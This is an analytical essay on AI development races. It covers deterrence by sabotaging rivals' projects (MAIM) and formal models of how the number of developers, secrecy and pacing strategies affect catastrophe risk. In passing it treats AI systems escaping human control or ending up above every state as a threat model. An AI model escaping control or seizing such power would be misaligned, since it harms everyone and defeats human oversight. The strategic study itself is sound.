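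### Racing can cause a catastrophe without an attack

In most theories of great powers, the harm comes from a decision to attack. But a company that loses control of its AI system may harm its rivals, its customers and itself without meaning to. Rendall and colleagues compare this danger with the two older dangers of an arms race, losing the race and provoking a war. They add that a superintelligence beyond human control could end up above every state in the international hierarchy.

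Waltz's assumption that a gain for one rival is a loss for the other is weaker here, because both AI companies can lose. Deterrence is also limited, since a threat can discourage a risky project but can't prevent an accident in one that goes ahead. Oye's theory carries over best, because every company would benefit if all were careful, but each is tempted to leave the precautions to others. Jervis asks whether states can tell offensive from defensive forces. Companies similarly need to know whether a rival's training run is safe, but the rival itself may not know.

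### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies great-power theory to AI most directly. Dan Hendrycks directs the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their idea *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

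According to the deterrence argument, a state won't try to build superintelligence before anyone else if it expects its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals have reason to threaten sabotage because a state that succeeds and keeps control can dominate them, and if it loses control, they may die with everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list the means of attack in order of severity, from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks to physical strikes as a last resort. They agree that such deterrence, if it held, would slow both sides.

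The idea is partly a prediction. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates its central claim, that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into permanent dominance. If so, superpowers would threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, and policy could only make those threats less dangerous. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, that would take clear escalation protocols, transparency about AI infrastructure and data centres built away from cities. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which makes the same case, also calls for the United States to expand its capacity for cyberattack.

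The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on timing and on the size of the penalty:

| | Nuclear deterrence | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | Nuclear attack | A bid for superintelligence |
| When the rival must respond | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What the rival must detect | Nuclear explosions or missiles in flight | Progress inside data centres |
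| Penalty | Destroyed cities | A damaged project, unless the conflict escalates |

Suppose the state making the bid would gain V if its project succeeded and lose C if it were sabotaged, and its rivals have a probability q of stopping the project in time. Its expected gain is (1 − q)V − qC, so the threat deters it only if q is greater than V/(V + C). If the gain is nine times the loss, the rivals must be more than 90 per cent likely to succeed. If the loss is nine times the gain, as it might be with nuclear weapons, a probability above 10 per cent is enough. Sabotage therefore has to be far more reliable than nuclear retaliation to deter a state equally well.

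Critics doubt that rivals could track each other's AI progress well enough for deterrence to work. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its capability are imprecise. Brundage replies in part that frontier training needs large clusters of specialised chips, and outsiders can see their construction and energy use. These signs help a rival find a data centre, but they reveal much less about what the developer is training there. Even a well-informed rival may find the project hard to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if developers hardened their projects against hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would make deterrence dangerously unstable.

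Escalation is the most serious objection, because both leading AI countries have nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and his co-authors treat physical strikes as a last resort, and strikes on remote data centres would kill fewer civilians. But they would still be attacks on a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over research that seems harmless, but they add that a government might take the risk if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

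Red lines are also hard to set, because AI capability grows gradually and no obvious threshold marks a bid for dominance. In the RAND collection, Karl Mueller explains the general dilemma that a precise red line makes a threat more credible but lets an opponent safely go right up to it. He also notes that threats of punishment work poorly against attackers who expect to stay hidden. The proponents want rivals to agree on escalation protocols in advance, but rivals that could agree on what counts as a forbidden project would already have much of an arms-control treaty.

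The proposal works better as a warning that a secret national project could provoke an attack than as a plan for keeping the peace. It doesn't carry over to companies, because a company that sabotaged a competitor would face prosecution. But a foreign government could still target a company if it mistook the company's commercial training run for a national project.

### Is ambiguity or speed the greater danger?

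Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues in the RAND collection that the main danger is a long period before AGI in which states can't tell how capable their rivals are. Jervis's security dilemma is worst under such uncertainty, and Kreps blames it for the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. She thinks a faster and more open move to AGI would shorten this period, and that AGI could then help governments predict how a rival would interpret their actions.

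Brundage thinks the speed of competition makes several kinds of disaster more likely, including a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate a conflict before people can intervene. He notes that companies once held models back for months, but by 2025 they described external testing that lasted days or weeks. He argues that governments developed the habits and hotlines of the Cold War over decades, whereas AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months.

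The two also expect very different timetables. Kreps assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI tried the leading models on its own work, and the results suggest that his date may be too early. But if he is roughly right, the ambiguous period will be short anyway, and hurrying would gain little.

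Kreps's historical example also does little to support her case for speed. The Korean and Cuban crises came after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, so acquiring the technology did not end the ambiguity. Her proposal depends on governments and companies being able to follow one another's progress, but they could adopt the measures she suggests for this, such as tracking computing power, without speeding up. The collection's editors point out that competition may make that openness less likely.

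### How much would a lead decide?

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, doubts that being first to AGI would let one major power dominate another. In his essay for RAND, he argues that a state that can strike back with nuclear weapons after an attack is very hard to conquer, however small its economy, and gives North Korea as his example. To remove that protection, AGI would have to make possible a near-perfect first strike or a near-perfect defence, and he thinks decoys, mobile launchers and smuggled bombs could defeat both.

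If Fearon is right, one nuclear power overtaking another in AI is less dangerous than power transition theory suggests, and states have less reason to sabotage each other. But companies have no equivalent of nuclear weapons as a last resort. A company in second place depends on the law to protect it from the leader, so it is safe only while its government can still control the leader.

Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be probable even if it is hard to imagine. They also warn that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Mueller similarly argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whatever it can actually do. He advises the leading country not to oversell the technology, but notes that companies have strong incentives to oversell it to attract investment. AI companies can therefore profit from the kind of misjudgement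 that states make by mistake in Waltz's theory.

Fearon worries more about individuals and small groups using AI to make biological or chemical weapons. Theories of polarity are little help here, because such groups can do great harm without being poles.

### National security is not international security

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete hard for a healthy lead, so that it could use part of that lead for safety work and negotiate international rules from a position of strength. This resembles Wohlforth's argument for one dominant power, but Aschenbrenner is too quick to infer that what protects one country also protects the world. The Chinese government may feel threatened by a lead that American officials consider defensive. If China reacts by cutting its own safety work or attacking data centres, the lead may leave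 Americans less safe too.

Rendall and colleagues point out that the plan works only if China does not attack before the United States succeeds, and then either accepts American terms or is defeated with tolerable losses. They also note that a monopoly could empower a dictator inside the United States. Arbel and Tokson think that talk of a race can create one, because each country treats the other's investment as evidence of hostility. A supporter of Aschenbrenner could reply that restraint is useless if China will race regardless. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence, but they warn that it may start if it believes the United States is racing.

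Vaynman and Volpe propose a middle course, a cartel of leading states and companies. They think AI is too widely spread for one or even two powers to set the rules, and that private companies may matter as much as governments. They also expect ordinary arms control to fail, because military and civilian AI look so alike that inspectors would have to see commercial and military secrets to tell them apart. The cartel would instead require visible differences, such as digital watermarks or separate hardware for military systems. Companies would have reason to join because members could sell to governments at a premium and outsiders might lose access to valuable markets. But members could follow every rule on military AI and still race one another to superintelligence with civilian models.

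## Do more developers make the race faster and less safe?

Most formal models of AI competition imply that more developers mean more danger. Deutsch and Singer expected a larger number of great powers to be safer, and a few of the formal models similarly find that adding developers reduces danger once there are at least two. Nobody can check these models against a record of AI catastrophes, so they are most useful for showing which assumptions lead to which answer.

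### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a team can win by skimping on safety when µ is small.

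A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its *enmity* towards the others. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, and for a team with e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anybody is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. The cost is an extra probability d of disaster, but only if the team wins, which happens 1/n of the time. Gain and cost balance at

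s = µ/(en)

or at full safety if that number is above 1. The number of teams matters because of the cost. A team that expects to win one race in ten will rarely be the one whose shortcut causes the disaster, but the shortcut helps its chances just as much as it would with a single rival.

Armstrong and his co-authors also solved two cases in which the teams know more. The table shows the probability of disaster at an enmity of 0.5, calculated from their formulas.

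| What each team knows | Skill matters little (µ = 1): 2 teams | 5 teams | Skill matters a lot (µ = 5): 2 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams lower the risk only when capability matters a lot and each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. Only weak teams then take chances, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At this enmity, five teams become safer than two once µ passes about 3.8, when the risk is already below 6 per cent. When every team's capability is public, the leading team's safety depends on its lead over the second. The average lead is a third of µ with two teams and a sixth with five, so the leader is less cautious when there are five.

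More knowledge tends to make the teams less safe, because those that learn they are weak or closely followed cut their precautions. Benchmark scores make the capability of AI companies' released models nearly public, while unreleased models stay secret. The industry therefore falls between the last two rows, and the last row is probably the better guide because leads at the top are small and brief.

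Higher enmity always raises the risk in this model. This is a reason to merge teams or share discoveries even when the number of competitors is hard to change. In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, so it is less useful for judging the risk from careless teams behind the leader.

### Racing for a prize that nobody should want

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. If a fixed pool of industry resources is spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and both the pace of development and the risk of doom once AGI arrives increase.

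They also find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. With fewer firms, each can expect to gain from reaching it. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three researchers work, reports Wioletta Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hurt a firm even if it had stayed out of the race.

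For example, suppose that AGI built in a crowded race has a 60 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100. Otherwise the winner gains 100 and the others get nothing. On average, winning is worth 40 − 60 = −20, while losing is worth −60. Every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI, but a firm that expects somebody to build it would rather be the builder. This would explain why the head of an AI company might sincerely warn of extinction and ask for regulation while continuing to invest.

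Giving each firm more money and chips always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the risk of doom only when the number of firms is above the critical number. With fewer firms, it can lower the risk, because a firm with more resources can do safety work alongside its capability research. Limits on computing power could therefore increase the risk if governments had already reduced the number of firms, and Dziuda suggests combining fewer competitors with more support for each. Whether today's industry is above the critical number depends on how likely doom is and how much firms value winning, and there is no reliable estimate of either.

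The effect of an additional developer also depends on who it is. The same researchers find that a public project that puts safety first can improve the outcome, partly by leading private competitors to be more careful.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes the stronger claim that in a race between two players, a worse potential catastrophe does not make them more cautious. He uses the theory of *real options*, which puts a value on being able to make an irreversible investment later. Normally a larger possible loss makes waiting more valuable. But if the catastrophe hits both players, a player that waits suffers just as much when its rival's system fails.

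Suppose deployment has a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, in which each player loses D, and otherwise the first player to deploy gains W. Going first is worth 0.5W − 0.5D and letting the rival go first is worth −0.5D, so going first is better by 0.5W however large D is. Tan calls the conditions under which both players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", which grows as D grows.

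The cancellation holds only if waiting doesn't make a catastrophe less likely. If one player's delay lowered the probability from 50 to 45 per cent, waiting would save 0.05D, and the player would wait if the catastrophe were more than ten times as bad as the prize is good. Tan's result therefore fits best where one developer's restraint has little effect on the risk. That is more plausible with ten developers than with two, although his model has only two players.

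Tan proposes two ways to eliminate the suicide region: make a developer liable for twice the loss D, or have the winner share the prize. He acknowledges that a court can't collect damages after human extinction, but argues that the threat of liability could still deter developers because they can't tell beforehand whether a failure would be survivable. Sharing the prize has much the same effect as lowering enmity in Armstrong's model.

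### The price of a month's delay

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much safer a month's delay would have to make the world for a racing developer to accept it. His model covers a takeoff period, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each developer reserves 5 per cent of its computing power for safety and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and its customers. Unless a catastrophe at any developer destroys everything, one developer wins a commercial prize and the others keep their ordinary businesses.

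The danger builds up as *cumulative hazard*, the sum of the monthly risks over the whole period. A cumulative hazard of H means that the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H), so a hazard of 1.39 corresponds to 75 per cent. A racing developer accepts another month only if a month's delay by everyone would cut cumulative hazard by at least

Nr + k(N − 1)p

- N is the number of developers.
- r is the monthly discount rate, or how much value a payoff loses when it comes a month later. Gan sets it at 0.25 per cent.
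- k measures how much an early arrival helps. At Gan's value of 0.075, a head start of a month raises a developer's odds against a rival by about 8 per cent, and a year multiplies them by 2.5.
- p is the prize's share of everything the developers have at stake. If the prize is worth three times one developer's ordinary business, p is 60 per cent with two developers, 50 per cent with three and 43 per cent with four.

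With three developers, each gains 2.75 per cent by arriving a month sooner, of which 0.25 comes through discounting and 2.5 through better odds of winning. A developer that slows down alone removes only its own third of the industry's hazard, so it will slow down only if a month's delay by all three would remove at least three times 2.75, or about 8.3 per cent. At the model's starting point, a cut of that size would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 per cent.

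| Developers | Nr | k(N − 1)p | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.5% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 1.0% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Any number under a common rule | – | – | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

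If the developers follow a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they all arrive together, so the prize gives them no reason to hurry. The rule also takes all of the hazard into account, which leaves discounting as the only reason for speed. The same is true if N = 1, so a lone developer in this model is as patient as an industry that coordinates perfectly. The rule that gives 6 per cent would nearly halt capability research. If the rule could delay arrival by no more than 12 months, the best figure the developers could achieve would be 47 per cent.

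These percentages rest on assumed inputs and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 per cent and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose k so that three racing developers would spend half their computing power on capability research. The middle row of the table is therefore an assumption, and the model adds the comparison with the other rows. When Gan refits the model to a 25 per cent risk at full speed, a common rule lowers that risk to about 4 per cent. If the risk at full speed is below about 12 per cent, no value of k reproduces the assumed racing speed, and he reports that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 per cent.

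Delay is valuable in the model because safety research continues in the meantime, and a year of research cuts the hazard at every later stage by nearly two-thirds. If developers learned nothing from safety research, a slower takeoff would only expose the world to dangerous systems for longer, and developers would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. The benefit of slowing down therefore depends on time making AI safer, however many developers there are.

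Gan separates two reasons for racing: developers compete for the prize, and each takes only part of the hazard into account. If the prize went to a developer at random, the risk would fall from 75 to 12 per cent. If the contest remained but each developer took full account of the hazard from its own research, the risk would be 33 per cent. Developers race as fast as they do in the baseline only when both reasons are present, because the second multiplies the first. In this model, a seven-week lead, the recent median, would raise a developer's chance of beating two equally advanced rivals only from 33 to 36 per cent, but the developer would bear only a third of the added danger.

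Extra safety work also reduces risk less than it would if developers kept to the same speed. When Gan raises every developer's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, the developers respond by spending 75 per cent on capability research, and the risk falls only to 54 per cent.

In Gan's model, if every developer published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each developer's research would speed up all the others. Each would then weigh the full hazard against the full gain from arriving sooner, and would slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone enforcing it. This requires complete and immediate publication, because a delay gives the publisher a head start and any research kept secret brings back part of the race. Leaks and distillation already move ideas between companies, but slowly and incompletely, so they remove only some of the incentive to race. The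 model leaves out foreign rivals. It also covers only loss of control over AI, not the harm people might do with the published findings.

### Are two rivals the worst number?

A year before the joint paper, one of its three researchers published *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), which presents a model in which the danger is greatest with two competitors. Each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make a player stronger, but a catastrophe follows if the loosest player crosses a threshold that nobody knows in advance. The player most eager to win determines how loose the restrictions are, and the others match it even if they value winning less, because a player stricter than the loosest one gives up strength without making anyone safer.

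If v is the value of winning to that player, measured against a loss of 1 in a catastrophe, Polborn's condition implies that its temptation to loosen is proportional to

(N − 1)v / (N(N + v))

| Players | Prize worth half the loss (v = 0.5) | Prize worth three times the loss (v = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| 3 | 0.095 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.321 |
| 5 | 0.073 | 0.300 |
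| 10 | 0.043 | 0.208 |

The temptation appears when a second player enters and eventually declines as more join, because in a large field a small gain in strength is unlikely to change who wins. But two is the worst number of players only if the prize is worth less than the loss. Polborn states the result for small prizes, and by the formula the worst number is three when the prize is three times the loss. Assuming that the prize is small relative to the loss seems reasonable for human extinction, but less so for a company that sees the worst case as bankruptcy.

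Gan reaches almost the same curve by changing one assumption. In his main model, a fourth developer cuts each developer's share of the hazard from a third to a quarter and leaves the industry's total unchanged at any given speed. In the variant, each developer carries a fixed amount of hazard, so a fourth adds to the total. The contest part of the hurdle then has the same form as Polborn's formula with v = 3. The hurdle is 7.5 per cent a month for two developers, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five, so research effort can fall after the third.

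Total risk still rises with each added developer in every case Gan calculated, from one developer to five. Going from four developers to five increases the number of places where something can go wrong by a quarter, so each would have to cut its own hazard by a fifth to keep total risk the same. In Polborn's model, by contrast, a second developer adds no danger if it has the same level of restriction as the first.

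The disagreement is therefore about whether each developer adds a separate risk of catastrophe. If any AI above some unknown level of capability would escape control, the risk depends only on how far the boldest developer goes, as in Polborn's model. If a catastrophe is more likely to come from a botched training run or a poorly secured data centre, every developer adds its own risk. Both kinds of danger seem real, so extra developers probably raise the total risk even if each becomes somewhat more careful. Under Polborn's assumptions, a newcomer that wants to win more than the others do can also make every developer more reckless.

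### When caution pays

Supporters of competition argue that it can lead to a race to the top, in which developers win customers by being safer. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models a version of this. In each round, two developers split a market worth 4 in proportion to their speed. The careful one pays 1 for precautions and moves at speed 1, while the careless one pays nothing and moves at speed 1.5. With some probability, the careless developer is found out and sells nothing that round, and a careful rival gets the whole market.

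Against a careful rival, a developer earns 1 per round if it is careful. If it is careless, it earns 2.4 multiplied by the probability that it isn't caught. It therefore earns more by being careful if the chance of being caught is above 58 per cent. Against a careless rival, the threshold is about 43 per cent. These figures leave out any disaster and the prize for finishing first.

The final prize can outweigh the sales a developer loses by being careless. If the race lasts a million rounds, a prize of 10,000 adds almost nothing per round, so sales determine which strategy earns more. If it lasts 100 rounds, a careless winner collects an average of 150 per round from the prize alone, so losing a few sales hardly matters. Competition for customers can therefore reward safety in an ordinary software market but fail to do so in a short race to superintelligence. Customers also have to be able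 to see the danger. They notice a chatbot that invents legal cases, but they are less likely to notice that a company skipped a test for loss of control.

In the same simulations, limiting each player to four or eight rivals instead of the whole population made almost no difference. Unsafe play became much rarer when a few players had many connections and most had few. That might mean regulators could concentrate on the most influential companies, as Cimpeanu and his co-authors suggest. But the simulated populations had at least a hundred players, which copied their more successful peers, and far fewer companies are developing frontier AI.

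Developers may also delay a release to learn from a rival's mistakes. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, describe two firms that can each release a system now or test it privately and decide later. An early release wins market share and reveals whether the system is safe. Because the firms use similar technology, the rival also learns something about its own system.

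For a given first-mover advantage, the result depends on how likely the technology is to be unsafe. At lower risk, both firms may release too early for fear of losing the market. At higher risk, each may wait for the other to experiment, so they release fewer systems than would maximise their joint profit. At very high risk, neither releases, which is also what they would choose if they decided jointly.

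When rivals use similar technology, each can learn more from the other's release, which is a reason to wait. But if one system is safe, the other is also more likely to be safe, so a firm loses more by coming second. Good private testing reduces a firm's need to learn from its rival, but the firms may still race for market share. The model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after one period. That is realistic for a faulty product, but much less so for published weights or an AI that has escaped control, so the incentive to wait doesn't resolve Tan's concern about irreversible deployment.

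One developer's caution might also spread to others. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy of applying stronger safeguards to more capable models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within nine months. Rivalry may have helped the idea spread, though Brundage pointed out that all three policies allowed the company to relax its safeguards if competitors did. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors expect that if a firm credibly committed to moving more slowly, its rivals would slow down too.

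In Gan's model, how rivals respond to one developer's small slowdown depends on the number of developers, N. They slow down too only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times one developer's ordinary business. Any prize is enough with two developers, but it must be worth more than three times the business with three developers and more than eight times with four. Below that level rivals speed up, so a small slowdown is more likely to backfire when there are more developers. A drastic slowdown has more effect. If one of three developers cut its capability research to 0.06 per cent of its computing power, the others would cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk would fall from 75 to 57 per cent. That reduction is about a quarter of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three.

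### People in a simulated race

Evidence on how people behave in such races is scarce. Fernández Domingos and Han (July 2026) reported a laboratory test in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Participants played in pairs and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. But each Unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that it had a 20 per cent chance of ending each round.

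The researchers varied the maximum risk of a setback, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent. They preregistered the hypothesis that a higher maximum would make people more careful, but it didn't. Participants chose Unsafe about as often at 60 per cent as at 90. The researchers also expected a separate measure of each person's appetite for risk to predict their choices, but it didn't.

They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that participants copied their opponents. The odds of a participant choosing Unsafe were about 80 per cent higher if the opponent had just chosen it. People whose first choice was Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

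The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice. After a player had chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, a larger lead made another Unsafe choice slightly more likely. The researchers chose these analyses after their original hypotheses had failed, so the results need replication before anyone relies on them.

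If the pattern holds, it supports the concern that AI companies take more risks after losing the lead. But participants in the experiment risked only their own winnings, while an AI developer's shortcuts may endanger everyone. Every race also had two players, so the results can't show whether a third or fourth rival would have made players more careless.

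## Can rival developers slow down together and keep to it?

In the laboratory race, people were more likely to play safe after their opponent had done so. AI developers might restrain one another in a similar way, without a government forcing them. Whether they can depends on what each would do if it were sure its rival would hold back.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Suppose two developers can each build a very powerful system now or hold back until they can build it safely. If both hold back, each gets 0. If either builds now, there is some chance of a catastrophe in which each loses 90. If no catastrophe follows, the developer that finishes first gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both build now, each has an even chance of finishing first.

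When the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent, the average payoffs are as follows, with A's first in each cell:

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| A builds | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Whatever B does, A does better by building, because it gets 5 instead of 0 if B doesn't build and −4.5 instead of −14 if B does. B is in the same position, so both build, although both would be better off if neither did. Promising not to build doesn't help, because each developer would gain by breaking its promise.

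When the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent, the same choices have these payoffs:

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| A builds | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

This is a *stag hunt*, named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag if both stay at their posts, but either can leave to catch a hare alone. If B holds back, A now wants to hold back too, because it would lose 10 by building alone, but if B builds, A still builds. It is stable for both to hold back or for both to build, and which happens depends on what each developer expects the other to do.

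The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the probability of catastrophe passes

W/(W + D)

where W is the gain from winning and D is the loss in a catastrophe. In this example the turning point is 10 per cent. It would be 50 per cent if a catastrophe were only as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it were 99 times as bad. People who call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma are therefore making a claim about these quantities, whether or not they realise it.

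The more a developer loses by coming second, the surer it must be that its rival will hold back, though the turning point stays the same. At a 20 per cent risk, A should hold back if it thinks B is at least 44 per cent likely to do the same. If the loss from coming second were 30 instead of 10, the figure would be 62 per cent. Developers need the most trust just above the turning point. At a 12 per cent risk, with the original payoffs, A would have to be 81 per cent sure of B.

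Tan found that a worse catastrophe doesn't make a player more willing to wait. That result applies when the rival builds anyway, which is the right-hand column of these tables. It doesn't rule out restraint between developers that expect each other to hold back.

The developers may also disagree about the risk. If A puts it at 20 per cent and B at 5 per cent, B will build regardless of what A does, and A, expecting this, will build too. The least worried developer can start a race that the others would have avoided. This is more likely with more rivals, as Oye's argument about large groups implies. If A had four rivals deciding independently, each would have to be about 82 per cent likely to hold back for A to have the 44 per cent assurance it needs that all of them will.

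### Pacing a rival

Real developers can watch each other and change speed throughout the race. This makes restraint easier in one respect, because a rival can respond to cheating before the race is over.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two rival firms that each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its progress so far. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and of society's preparations, rises at a steady speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the hazard rises or stays the same as that firm gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

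Until then, each firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at a smaller rate β as its rival's does. Firms discount future profits at a rate r. If both firms pace, which here means moving along the threshold at speed g, each receives

1/(r − g(α − β))

for every unit of profit it started with. If both race at full speed, each receives

1/(r − (α − β) + h)

where h is the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make racing worth exactly what it is worth under the real, changing one. Joint pacing pays at least as much as joint racing when

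h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth that both firms give up by pacing, so the condition compares the danger of racing with the cost of avoiding it.

Fudenberg and Koh use an example with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2. The firms give up 0.5 by pacing together. A firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − g)α, or 1.0, because its rival's progress keeps eating into its profits. These two numbers separate three regions:

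| Effective hazard | Each firm's payoff if both race | Each firm's payoff if both pace | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (below 0.5) | 0.435 | 0.400 | Racing only |
| 0.9 (between 0.5 and 1.0) | 0.345 | 0.400 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 (above 1.0) | 0.313 | 0.400 | Pacing only |

The middle region works like a stag hunt. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms prefer that both pace, but a firm whose rival will race regardless does best by racing too. Fudenberg and Koh calculate that, against such a rival, a firm with a small lead would get a payoff of 0.3448 if it raced throughout and 0.3396 if it slowed down until the rival caught up and then raced again. Slowing down would lower its payoff by about 1.5 per cent, which is enough to make it race.

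Where only racing is stable, both firms earn more by racing than they would if both paced, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. Racing may still be worse for everyone else, since the only disaster losses the model includes are the firms' own lost profits. Firms that also cared about the harm to the public would pace at lower levels of danger. If they don't care about that harm, better communication between them won't help, and somebody else has to impose the limit or make them pay for the harm.

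Fudenberg and Koh study strategies that two firms can use to hold each other to a slower pace, or "pacing". In the first, a firm that falls behind runs at full speed until it catches up, while the leader waits, and then both pace. Neither firm can therefore count on keeping a lead. In the other, both firms pace, but if either departs from the agreed path, both race forever. When the hazard is never high enough to make a firm slow down alone, this threat can sustain permanent pacing if and only if both firms do at least as well by pacing as by racing.

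Starting early makes pacing much easier. A pause doesn't remove the danger from existing systems, so firms far past the threshold would have to give up growth for a long time while still risking disaster. In the example, if the hazard jumps to a constant 0.9 at the threshold, two tied firms will pause only if safety can catch up within about 0.12 units of time. After racing for about that long, they would no longer pause. A unit is the time a firm at full speed takes to raise its capability by 1, so it doesn't convert into months.

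Faster safety research also helps, because it lets firms grow quickly without passing the threshold. If g were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the two cutoffs would fall from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.1 and 0.2. The model treats the speed of safety research as fixed, but real developers influence it by deciding how much to spend on safety. The model also has only two firms, both of which can see exactly where the threshold lies. The threat to race forever would be harder to use with ten developers because, as Oye argued about punishing cheats in large groups, it would also hurt those that had kept to the agreement.

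### Hidden systems

AI companies use their newest systems internally before they sell them, so a rival may not learn about an advance until later. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between development and release. A firm that secretly speeds up during the lag builds a lead, and its rival can't close that lead by racing later because neither firm can go faster than full speed.

With the constant hazard of 0.9, a firm gets 0.400 by pacing. If it cheats on the arrangement, it gets 0.360 with a lag of 0.1 units of time, 0.382 with a lag of 0.3 and 0.410 with a lag of 1.0. Pacing therefore holds only up to a lag of about 0.61. Beyond that, secrecy turns the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm would gain by cheating even though both still prefer joint pacing to joint racing.

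Secrecy has this effect only at intermediate levels of danger. If the danger is low enough that firms prefer racing, they race even with transparency. If it is high enough that a firm would want to slow down even while its rival raced, firms keep to the slower pace however long the lag.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators follow their internal research. This would shorten the lag without making the research public. The evaluators would have to monitor systems during training, because tests just before release come too late to stop a firm from building a hidden lead.

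### What the developers said and did in 2026

Several AI company leaders said in 2026 that the industry should slow down, and OpenAI and Anthropic reported pausing some of their work for weeks at a time. But none of the leading developers accepted a limit on its speed that anyone else could enforce.

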